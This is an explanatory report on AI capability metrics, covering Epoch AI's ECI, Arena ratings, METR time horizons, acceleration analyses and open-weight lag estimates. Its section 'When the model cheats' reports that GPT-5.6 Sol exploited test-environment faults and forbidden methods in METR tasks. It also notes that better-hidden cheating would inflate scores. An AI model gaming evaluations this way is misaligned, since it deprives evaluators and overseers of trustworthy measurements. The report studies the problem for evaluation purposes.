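ARC-AGI separates models near its own level sharply but soon saturates. WeirdML separates them less clearly but stays useful for longer.

### How overlapping results fix the scale

Epoch AI estimates capability, difficulty and slope from the scores alone, by looking for the values that would best reproduce them. This works because many models have scores on more than one benchmark.

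Suppose models A and B take the invented benchmark above and score 50% and 73%. By the formula, B is 10 points more capable than A. Models B and C then take a harder benchmark with the same slope and score 27% and 50%, which puts C 10 points above B. C is therefore 20 points above A, although the two never took the same test. This comparison is possible only because B took both tests. B's two scores also show that the second benchmark is 20 points harder than the first.

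Real fits must also estimate the slopes, so they need many such links. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations, and left out any model with three or fewer scores. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an outside summary, Anthropic's internal version of the ECI shares so few results with the public data that its scores are not directly comparable.

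Even perfect data would not determine the scale's zero or unit, so Epoch AI has to choose them, as the inventors of temperature scales did. Adding 100 to every capability and difficulty doesn't change the predicted scores, because the differences between them stay the same. Doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope doesn't change the predicted scores either. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. (In its early data, the upper anchor is GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort, and the same model at high effort gets 149.6.) In the original paper's units, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.81 and GPT-5 scored 2.65. An ECI of 150 means nothing by itself, and a model at 165 is not 10% more capable than one at 150.

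Ho and colleagues looked for the single set of values that best fit the observed scores. In November 2026 the index switched to a Bayesian model, according to Epoch AI's page on Alexander Barry, the statistician who leads its capabilities tracking. The new version produces thousands of complete sets of values, called draws, that are plausible given the data. A model's published ECI is its average across the draws, and the published interval contains the middle 90% of them. The two anchor models have no interval, because every other model's position is relative to theirs.

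The Bayesian version also estimates how noisy each benchmark is. If μ is the score the formula predicts, actual scores should scatter around it with

standard deviation = 2s_b√(μ(1 − μ))

where s_b is the benchmark's noise at an expected score of 50%. With s_b at 10 percentage points, a model that should score 90% would typically land within about 6 points of that. Epoch AI assumes nothing about how capability relates to release date, company or training compute, so any trend over time comes from the scores themselves.

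The intervals matter for naming a leader. In the data that Epoch AI used on September 1, 2026, before the switch, Claude Fable 5 led with 162.5 and a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8. GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were all within 1.5 points of it. The models' separate intervals overlap so much that they do not show how likely it is that Fable 5 was really ahead. With the Bayesian version, anyone who has the draws can estimate the probability that one model is ahead of another by counting the share of draws in which it scores higher.

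### Averages and votes

Artificial Analysis uses a simpler method. Its Intelligence Index is a weighted average of benchmark scores, with weights the company chooses. Readers can check the arithmetic, and the company runs the tests itself, so the set-up is consistent across labs. But every model needs a score on every test, and the average cannot rise above 100.

To keep the index from saturating, Artificial Analysis replaces old benchmarks with harder ones in new versions, which can change a model's score a great deal. Suppose a model gets 95%, 90%, 80%, 40% and 20% on five equally weighted tests, for an average of 65%. If two new tests, on which it scores 30% and 25%, replace the two easiest, its average drops to 39% even though the model hasn't changed. Measuring a trend across versions therefore requires running old models on the new tests, which is impossible for models that labs have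 withdrawn.

An average also treats equal gains in score alike, whether a model goes from 5% to 10% on a benchmark or from 50% to 55%. In the ECI formula with a slope of 0.1, the first gain requires 7.5 more points of capability and the second requires 2.

Arena needs no answer key. It works backwards from visitors' votes between pairs of unnamed models to the ratings that best explain those votes. If R_A and R_B are the ratings of two models, the chance that A wins, ties aside, is

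P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A model with a 100-point lead wins 64% of the time, and one with a 400-point lead wins 91%. The 49 points that separated Claude Opus 4.6 from the best open-weight model in March 2026 correspond to a 57% win rate. The curve that converts rating gaps to win rates is the same S-shaped curve the ECI uses, except that it compares a model with a rival model instead of a benchmark and has the same slope for every contest. As with the ECI, only differences between ratings have meaning.

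Arena can't saturate the way a fixed test does, because stronger models keep joining. However, its votes only record which answer people preferred. Voters may favour a pleasant style, and they may not notice an error in a proof they can't follow. Ratings also don't show which tasks a model can complete. According to Epoch AI's FAQ, the ECI leaves out such ratings because its formula needs scores between 0 and 1. The two scales are therefore largely separate evidence, although labs can tune models for either one, and Arena lets them test variants privately first.

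### Has progress sped up?

Epoch AI has used the ECI several times to test whether the best models are improving faster than they used to. An early test covered 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025, 17 of which set records. Epoch AI compared a single straight line through the records with two lines that met at a bend, and tried 5,000 possible dates for the bend. The best-fitting date was April 8, 2024. The record rose by 8.3 points a year before then and 15.5 afterwards, a ratio of 1.85, which Epoch AI rounded to a 90% acceleration in its headline.

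Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so Epoch AI used criteria that penalise the extra flexibility. The bent line still scored better, both on the original data and in 80% to 90% of 2,000 resampled datasets, depending on the criterion. The size and timing of the change are much less certain. The 90% interval for the ratio runs from 1.3 to 3.1, and for the date from March 2023 to August 2024. Epoch AI didn't include a smooth curve in this test, so the results can't distinguish a sudden change from a gradual one.

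Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) compared eight trends. In the formulas, y is capability, t is time and the other letters are constants to estimate.

| Trend | Formula | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | a + bt | Constant progress |
| Reasoning split | Two separate lines | Reasoning models follow their own trend |
| Piecewise linear | One line, with a bend if the data justify it | A change of pace at one date |
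| Log-augmented | a + t(b + c ln t) | Very gentle acceleration |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Steady acceleration |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Acceleration at a rate set by p |
| Exponential | a + be^(ct) | Growth by a constant proportion |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Growth without limit by a finite date |

Reasoning models are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI released the first ones, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024.

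Epoch AI tested how well each curve forecast later data. It fitted the curve to the early data, measured its error over the following six months, then added one more observation and repeated the process. Curves that overfit past data do poorly on this test. Epoch AI applied it to the ECI, METR's time horizons, an index of maths benchmarks and an index built from WeirdML. The first three showed strong evidence of acceleration. Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best overall, with reasoning models starting from a higher level and improving two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so the shape of the growth remains uncertain.

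These three measures overlap. FrontierMath and OTIS Mock AIME count towards both the ECI and the maths index, and all three lean towards programming and maths. Labs have worked hard on those two fields, which are well suited to reinforcement learning because computers can check the answers. Epoch AI warns that progress in other skills may not have sped up as much.

A single straight line fitted the WeirdML index best. WeirdML gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent training has not focused on such conditions. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a real change of pace.

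By September 2026, Epoch AI had enough data to estimate that reasoning models were improving by 14 points a year and non-reasoning models by 6. These two trend lines help explain why the earlier test put the bend five months before the first reasoning model came out. When o1-mini was released, the reasoning line was almost five points above the other. The earlier test used two lines that had to meet, so it couldn't reproduce this jump and had to start the steeper line early. Extended backwards, the reasoning line crosses the non-reasoning line in February 2024, close to the bend that Epoch AI found.

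Reasoning may not be the whole explanation. The record for non-reasoning models rose by less than 4 points in the 15 months between GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then by nearly 8 in the eight months to GPT-4.5. This is weak evidence that non-reasoning models were also improving faster from mid-2024, because GPT-4's score is uncertain by several points either way. Epoch AI notes that several changes arrived together, including heavier use of reinforcement learning and more computation when answering.

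Since then, the pace on the ECI has been steady. The record rose 13.4 points in the 11 months from o1-mini to GPT-5, and 12.5 in the ten months from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5. Epoch AI's trend line, fitted to models released up to June, gives 165.8 for mid-September. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came out that month and scored 166, according to Epoch AI. So the ECI supports one acceleration around 2024 and shows no second one among public models through September. In simulations, Epoch AI could reliably detect a doubling of the pace within two to three months, but real accelerations may be more gradual and therefore harder to detect.

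### One number for many skills

The ECI assumes that a single number can describe a model's ability, which Ho and colleagues admit is false. They kept the assumption because it was simple and worked fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula explained about 81% of the variation on average. Models that do well on one benchmark also tend to do well on others. Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 means that two benchmarks rank the models identically. The median was still 0.68 for pairs of benchmarks from different fields.

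Part of this agreement comes from comparing old models with new ones. Epoch AI points out that models released years apart will differ on almost any task, which raises the correlations. Someone choosing between two models from the same month has less reason to trust a single ranking.

In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Epoch AI looked for a second dimension by finding the combinations of scores that vary most between models. It found that general capability accounted for about half the variation. The next combination was borderline significant. Models that ranked high on it were good at operating software and doing office tasks but weaker at vision and advanced maths. Epoch AI called it "Claudiness" because the top five were all Claude models, while the bottom five were all from OpenAI.

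If one underlying ability drives all the scores, a model with a high ECI should also do well on tasks nobody has tested. If labs have instead trained each skill separately, the scores will rise together for as long as labs pay for them all, and a high ECI is little help in predicting how a model will do on an untested skill. Epoch AI takes the second dimension as weak evidence for separate skills.

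The difference can change who leads. Epoch AI also publishes versions of the index for maths and software engineering alone.

| September 2026 | General ECI | Software engineering |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 164 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | 167 |

Astra also set a record of 170 on the maths version. A mathematician and a company buying a coding model could therefore reasonably choose different labs.

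A single scale works even less well for comparing models with people. Most people find ARC-AGI's puzzles easy and do little better than guessing on GPQA's science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern, so no single ranking can reproduce both results. In the summer of 2026, researchers outside Epoch AI rebuilt the index with four skills and added groups of people, from average adults to committees of experts, as test-takers. The rebuilt index weights the four skills differently for each benchmark, and strength in one skill can make up for weakness in another. The researchers based each skill's name on the benchmarks that depended on it most: fluid intelligence (abstract puzzles), scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities (long tasks) and legacy question-answering.

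The four-skill model predicted held-out scores much better than a single number did. In most of its runs, the best AI models had passed every human group on scientific knowledge, roughly matched skilled generalists on long tasks, and still trailed experts on abstract puzzles. But only 6% of the possible pairings of test-taker and benchmark had scores, and at first the four-skill model found different skills in different runs. The researchers had to add assumptions, such as that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything and that new versions of an AI model usually improve on old ones. Even then, people's estimated skill at long tasks was much lower in four of the ten runs, which would mean that AI was close to passing all the human groups. The evidence for several skills is strong, but there are too few scores to measure each skill reliably.

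### What a point is worth

Epoch AI intends the scale to be linear, so that going from 100 to 110 is as impressive as going from 140 to 150. Whether it is linear depends partly on the shape of the S-curve. The formula assumes that the benchmarks' curves differ only in difficulty and slope, and that on any benchmark, going from 27% to 50% takes as much added capability as going from 50% to 73%. The scores don't prove this, and a somewhat different curve might fit them about as well. Using a different curve would hardly change the order of the models, but it would change the distances between them, which any claim of acceleration depends on.

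Epoch AI acknowledges that other things people care about may not increase linearly with ECI scores. When the index launched, a gain of five points corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon. Steady growth in the ECI therefore corresponds to exponential growth in the time horizon, and neither measure can show which pattern better describes the models' real usefulness.

A more specific objection is that the speed-up in 2024 may partly reflect a change in what the benchmarks test. Many new benchmarks appeared from that year onwards, mostly in maths, coding and multi-step reasoning, which are the strengths of reasoning models. By one outside estimate, they are about 1.5 times as steep as older benchmarks on average. The ECI formula can allow for steeper slopes, but not for a change in the skills tested. If the mix moved towards certain skills just as models became good at them,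 the ECI would overstate the speed-up in general ability.

The maths index and METR's measure are open to the same objection, since each joins older, easier tasks to newer, harder ones, so their agreement with the ECI is less reassuring. WeirdML is a single benchmark and shows no acceleration, which fits this explanation as well as Epoch AI's. To test the explanation, one could score each model only on benchmarks older than the model and see whether the bend remains. Saturation would make this difficult, because few old benchmarks can still separate the best models. There is good evidence that the labs' models have improved faster on maths and coding benchmarks since 2024, but much weaker evidence that their general ability has grown twice as fast.

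### Thin coverage and self-reported scores

The ECI's precision depends on which tests each model has taken. Under the current rules, Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%, after adjustment for things like guessing. Scores outside that range carry little information, because small differences in them correspond to large differences in the ECI. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.1, an extra two percentage points correspond to 0.8 ECI points at a score of 50%, but 5.3 points at 95%. The best models have the fewest useful results, because they score near the maximum on so many of the tests. New and very hard benchmarks have few high scores, and Ho and colleagues think the formula overestimates their difficulty.

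Some individual estimates are therefore very imprecise. In Epoch AI's September data, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max had an ECI of 143.8, with an interval extending up to 157.8. Scores also change as new results come in, because Epoch AI fits all the models and benchmarks together. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 161.1 on September 1 to 162 about two weeks later, an increase of more than half the gap that had separated the top four models.

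Epoch AI runs some of the tests itself in a consistent set-up and takes other scores from benchmark makers, outside leaderboards and the labs' own reports. The outside results often use different harnesses for different models, with the effects described earlier. Epoch AI acknowledges that labs may publish only their best results, which could bias the index. It tries to limit this mainly by including its own runs and independent leaderboards, which report scores whether or not they are favourable to the lab. This reduces the bias but doesn't remove it, and it doesn't correct for a lab training its model to do well on the benchmarks themselves.

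The dilution is weakest for a newly released model, because the lab's own figures may make up much of the evidence. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.1, a lab's harness that lifts a score from 50% to 55% adds two ECI points to the ability implied by that score, while a lift from 90% to 95% adds seven and a half. Other results for the same model would reduce the effect on the overall estimate, but with only four or five of them, one score raised this way could change which lab appears to lead.

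## Measuring progress by the length of tasks AI can complete

Unlike the ECI, METR's time horizon is expressed in a familiar unit, the time a task takes a skilled person. A model with a two-hour horizon has about an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours. METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025), and its chart of horizons against release dates soon became the usual evidence that AI is improving exponentially.

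### From human time to a success curve

METR first finds out how long each task takes people. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the model. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, METR counts it as a two-hour task. If METR has no reliable timings, it uses experts' estimates or the times from its own quality checks.

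METR then tests the model, first using a small set of practice tasks to choose a harness and fix failures unrelated to ability. On the main set, the model gets six independent runs at each task, and software scores the results. Reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating, and METR also checks that the model had enough tokens to finish. All this takes at least one to two weeks.

Finally, METR fits a curve to the results:

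P(success) = σ(β(log₂ H − log₂ t))

Here t is the time the task takes a human, H is the model's 50% time horizon, β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the logistic function from the ECI formula. The two methods are similar, with H corresponding to capability and log₂ t to difficulty, but Epoch AI infers difficulty from the models' scores, while METR bases it on how long tasks take people.

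In the 2025 paper, 80% horizons were about five times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to a β of about 0.6. With that slope, a model whose 50% horizon is one hour should do as follows:

| Human time for the task | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 12 minutes | 80% |
| 30 minutes | 65% |
| 1 hour | 50% |
| 2 hours | 35% |
| 5 hours | 20% |

The logarithm makes every doubling an equal step, so going from one hour to two counts as much as going from eight to sixteen.

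### What the number does not mean

The two hours in a two-hour horizon are the time a person would need for the task, not how long the model can work unattended. The model typically finishes the tasks it can do several times faster than a person would. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and the rate on a particular task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes when METR looked at its results on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours. It succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who knows which kind of task they have can therefore predict GPT-5's success much better than the 50% figure suggests.

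Each task has to be a single piece of work. METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could divide them up. For METR, a long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals a new problem.

METR's human times reflect how long a task takes a capable newcomer, such as a freelancer who has never seen the project. An employee who knows the code would often be faster. The tasks come mostly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and horizons in other fields can be very different. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found that horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning, though they were growing at similar rates. The horizon for Tesla's self-driving was growing more slowly, doubling about 0.6 times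 a year.

Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that the chart provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. Much of his case comes from METR's own list of how its tasks differ from real ones. METR's tasks have to be scorable by software. They involve no other agents, and they rarely require careful use of a limited resource or penalize mistakes. He also objects that METR timed a very small and unrepresentative group of people. This problem affects the horizons more than their growth rate. If METR's testers took twice as long as typical professionals on tasks of every length, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would be the same.

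### How fast the horizon has grown

The 2025 paper estimated a horizon of around 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then one of the best models. It found that the horizon of frontier models had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and that this growth might have sped up in 2024. According to Lee, METR's estimates for some well-known models by April 2026 were roughly as follows.

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon |
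|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

From GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6, the horizon doubled about seven and a half times in 35 months, or once every 4.7 months.

METR revised its method in January 2026. It enlarged its task set from 170 tasks to 228, repaired or re-timed 53 of the old ones, and raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. It then re-estimated the length of tasks that 14 models can complete and compared the trends.

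| Models released | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days (old estimates for the earliest models) |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The revision lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%, and raised GPT-5's by 55%. Lowering the older models and raising the newer ones made the trend steeper, although the models had not changed. METR attributes this mainly to the new tasks, which it thinks have a slightly different mix of difficulty. The new doubling time of 131 days is still within the old estimate's confidence interval of 129 to 211 days. But a drop of a fifth is large for a change of tasks, and anyone claiming that progress has accelerated has to allow for it.

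Doubling the length of a task may also add more difficulty for AI at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the 228 tasks with results from 26 AI systems, without assuming a straight-line relationship between the time a task takes humans and its difficulty for AI. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, but outside that range it rose nearly in proportion to the logarithm of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

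Some of the rapid growth after 2023 came from crossing this easy stretch. In METR's revised estimates, the horizon rose from under 4 minutes for GPT-4 to an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The easy stretch can't explain the growth after that. Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months later, had a horizon of 320 minutes, a doubling every 3.7 months.

### Running out of hard tasks

To measure a model's horizon, METR needs both tasks the model can do and tasks it can't. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks available, leaving few that could show the limit of its ability. METR estimated its horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. That was twice the estimate for GPT-5.2, released two months earlier, but the bottom of the interval was below GPT-5.2's estimate of about six hours. METR's David Rein warned that the measurement was extremely noisy.

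The additional long tasks reduced the uncertainty only briefly. They lowered the top of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times, but for Claude Opus 4.6, the next in the series, it was 5.5 times.

The long tasks also have the least reliable lengths. METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. If a task listed at twelve hours would really take a person four, a model that completes it still gets credit for a twelve-hour task. Errors in both directions weaken the measured relationship between length and success, so the fitted curve becomes too flat. That tends to make 80% horizons too short, and 50% horizons too long for models near the top of the range. In a March 2026 note on its modelling, METR suggested that correcting for this could lower the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but it couldn't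 rule out anything from no change to a 60% cut. Their 80% horizons should perhaps rise by about 20%.

In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks are eight hours or longer, so very few could help distinguish a 20-hour horizon from a 60-hour one. METR also doesn't test every important model. At the time of that update, it had not published a horizon for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, so the model with the highest point on the chart was not necessarily the most capable one on sale.

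### When the model cheats

GPT-5.6 Sol exposed another weakness. METR defines cheating as exploiting a fault in the test environment or using a method that the task forbids. Sol had the highest rate of detected cheating of any public model that METR had tested in its standard harness. METR could treat the cheating runs in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
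|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Outside the range METR can measure reliably |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |

Counting the runs as failures may underestimate Sol, because it might have been able to complete some of those tasks honestly. Counting them as successes gives it credit for work it didn't do. Discarding them left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for a model this capable. The top of the resulting interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

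METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement of Sol's capabilities. The highest is at least 24 times the lowest, a gap equal to about a year and a half of progress at a doubling time of 131 days. Charting only the usual figure of 11.3 hours would hide most of that uncertainty and place Sol slightly below Claude Opus 4.6, which was released months earlier.

METR thinks that the rate of cheating can depend on the harness's prompts and the exact wording of the tasks, as well as on the model. Evaluators can only reclassify the cheating they find, so a model that hid its cheating better would get a higher score without any added uncertainty.

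METR still had to judge how capable Sol was. It concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models at software and research, and could not fully automate AI research. It based this on benchmark results that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That is reasonable for a safety decision, but because the conclusion relies partly on the trend, it can't be used as evidence about the trend. If Sol had broken from the trend, this evaluation could easily have missed it.

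OpenAI's communications and legal staff also had to review and approve the post because METR had received confidential information. METR says it didn't change its conclusions in response to the review. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR advises the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### The November 2026 update

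METR published a broader set of tests on November 20, 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested public models on the skills needed to speed up AI research. They fitted time horizons and METR's own index, the MCI. They also included diagnostics for the time horizon, which Fithian had recommended reading alongside the estimates. According to the paper's full title, these capabilities also "are getting harder to measure".

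The new tests include tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original set, along with more open-ended work, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but the models did worse when the task required judgment. In one test they designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers considered none of them useful. In another they graded philosophical arguments less well than people did.

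The models are improving at evaluation design too. METR rated models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar" and newer ones, such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar". The count of useful evaluations stayed at zero over that year, so a chart of it would show no progress even though the ratings improved considerably. Neither the count nor the ratings give a doubling time. Matt Putz, one of the update's contributors, expects trends on hard-to-check work to remain difficult to establish.

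These tests are harder to score than the older ones. Software can score hundreds of coding runs the same way every time, but judging a proposed evaluation takes an expert, and experts may disagree. Computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests but said much more work was needed. Still, the results show that doing well on automatically scored tasks, which suit reinforcement learning, is a poor predictor of doing well at deciding what research to do.

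### Task lengths in real work

AI companies have begun to publish how often their agents succeed at tasks that staff give them. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Ramez Naam uses these figures to argue that METR's chart is badly misleading about real work. He puts the 80% horizon for work inside Google at about 9 minutes and inside OpenAI at about 16. METR's 80% horizon for Claude Mythos Preview was about 4 hours. Anthropic has not released comparable data, and it redacted most of the key evidence in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

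Naam's headline gaps are larger, at 33 times for OpenAI and 41 times for Google. But these compare the companies' figures with horizons projected from ECI scores, using the rule that five points mean a doubling of the horizon. The ratios imply projected 80% horizons of about 9 hours and 6 hours. The gaps shrink to 15 and 27 times when the companies' figures are compared with the 4 hours that METR measured for Mythos Preview. Those smaller figures probably make METR's chart look better than it should, since Mythos Preview dates from the spring and the company data include later models.

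Much of the gap follows from METR's definitions. Naam notes that a specialist might do one of METR's tasks up to ten times faster than the generally skilled programmers who set its official length. If the companies' times come from specialists, this difference alone could reduce his 33-fold gap to about 3-fold and his 41-fold gap to about 4-fold. Messier work could plausibly explain the rest, because METR has found that agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when automatic tests score it.

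The 80% threshold is also strict for real work. If more than a fifth of the requests at every length were impossible or too vague to complete, no model could reach 80%, however capable it was. Naam raised OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous or unsolvable requests and for faulty tools. He says the uncertainty doesn't change his overall conclusions much.

His objection therefore does little to weaken METR's claims. METR says that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can do eight hours of a professional's normal work, and it expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across the economy. The objection does weaken the common reading of the chart as a forecast of when AI will do whole research projects. A lab manager who relied on the chart to predict that agents would complete four-hour assignments 80% of the time would find that they succeed less often.

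Naam's claim about growth is more serious, because METR's defenders usually concede that the absolute time horizons are inaccurate and rely on the trend. He finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports the following success rates on real research tasks.

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
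|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

A rough fit of METR's kind of curve to these four numbers, with 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the typical task lengths, shows the 50% horizon rising from about 50 minutes to 2 hours 13 minutes. That is a doubling every five months, somewhat slower than METR's 131 days. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16, because the curve became flatter as success on long tasks improved.

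Two length bands aren't enough to determine a whole curve, and the 80% figures extrapolate it to tasks much shorter than any in the table. Even so, the calculation suggests that Naam and METR could both be right about growth. Agents may be getting much better at long assignments while still failing too many short ones for people to rely on them. METR has found similar growth at 50% and 80% on its own tidy tasks, so this pattern would be a real difference between its tests and office work.

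Success depends on the type of work as well as its length. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. The overall success rate could therefore change with the mix of requests, even if the agents' ability stayed the same. As staff come to trust their agents more, they will probably give them harder and vaguer work, which would make progress look slower than it is. METR avoids this problem by giving every model the same tasks.

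## Using release dates to measure who is ahead and by how much

Trackers can combine models' ECI scores or time horizons with their release dates to measure a lab's lead in two ways. One is the difference between two models' scores on the same day. The other is the *lag*, the time between one model reaching a level of capability and a later model matching it. On a chart of scores against dates, the score difference is a vertical distance and the lag is a horizontal one.

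The gap in score and the lag in time can change separately. On April 20, 2026, the Chinese lab Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model. Epoch AI gave it an ECI of 151.6, which was 6.1 points below GPT-5.4 Pro, then the highest-scoring closed model (one whose weights the lab keeps private). Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, and the gap grew to 7.8 points. K2.6's lag grew by only three days, because the new model didn't change the date when closed models first passed 151.6.

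Time lags between models are more stable than score gaps when the scale changes. In October 2025, Epoch AI likened an average gap of 7 points to the gap between o3 and GPT-5. In its May 2026 data, those two models were 2.7 points apart. Release dates don't change with the scale, although new estimates can change which older model counts as the match for a newer one.

### Epoch AI's four months

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had been four months behind the best closed ones, on average, since January. For each day from January 1 to May 28, it took the open-weight model with the highest ECI so far, then found the most recent date on which the leading model had not been significantly better. The time since that date was the day's lag.

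To decide what counts as significantly better, Epoch AI repeatedly resampled its benchmark scores at random, with some appearing more than once and others not at all. It re-estimated every model's ECI from each new dataset, and counted the open-weight model as having caught up with an older leader if it beat that leader in at least 5% of the datasets.

This rule favors the follower. Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.5 and came out on November 18, 2025, so on the point estimates alone Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind at its release. But suppose K2.6 beat GPT-5.2 Pro, a leader from December, in 6% of the datasets, and GPT-5.3 Codex, from February 5, in only 3%. The rule would then treat K2.6 as matching the frontier as it stood until February 5, a lag of two and a half months. Epoch AI reports that its average lag would rise from four months to six if the open-weight model's estimate had to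 be strictly higher.

The gap in points fits the longer figure better. It averaged 8 points (90% interval 7 to 11), about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, a gain that took OpenAI eight and a half months. At 14 points a year, Epoch AI's later estimate for reasoning models in general, the same gain would take about seven months. Four months is therefore closer to the shortest lag consistent with the scores than to a best guess.

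### Why other estimates differ

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) used a different scale, Artificial Analysis' Progress Index, which is meant for comparisons over time. On December 3, Kimi K3.1 Pro was the best open-weight model, with 337 points. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, had 323 points, a level Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier. The overall leader, Claude Fable 5.2, had 368 points.

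Raschka counts from the first day a public closed model matched or exceeded the follower's score, which is almost the same as Epoch AI's strict rule. His three-month gap for K3.1 Pro should therefore be compared with Epoch AI's six-month gap, not its four-month one. Open-weight models may have caught up somewhat since the spring, but one model's result on one day is weak evidence against an average taken over five months.

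The date of an estimate matters because a lag is smallest on the day the follower releases a model, then grows by one day every day until the follower releases something better. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind Fable 5.1 when Moonshot published its weights on November 4. By December 3 it was 93 days behind, although neither model had changed.

In cybersecurity, the measured gap between open-weight and closed models depends on the type of test. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which put open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months before it. In simulated attacks on whole networks, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. The institute considers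 the second result weaker evidence because it has few such simulations.

In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gave a longer lag for the newer GLM-5.3. Epoch AI scored the model at 160 on a cybersecurity version of the ECI, between GPT-5.4 (157, released in March) and GPT-5.5 (162, released in April). Epoch AI measured the lag from those releases to October, although GLM-5.3 had come out in August. AISI measured to the release date of the model that was catching up, and by that method GLM-5.3 was four or five months behind. The two estimates therefore don't show a growing gap.

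The lag also depends on the skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page puts it at about seven months on a test of reasoning about photos of half-built IKEA furniture. For software tasks, Mozilla, the nonprofit that makes the Firefox browser and campaigns for open models, used METR's time horizons to estimate a lag of 4.4 months, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. That estimate compares models running in data centres. Kimi K3, the July predecessor of K3.1 Pro, is about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's suggested set-up needs at least 64 accelerator chips. The best open-weight model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top of Artificial Analysis' index, and the best that fits on one chip scored 23 points below. A company that wants to run a model on its own machines may therefore be much more than 4.4 months behind.

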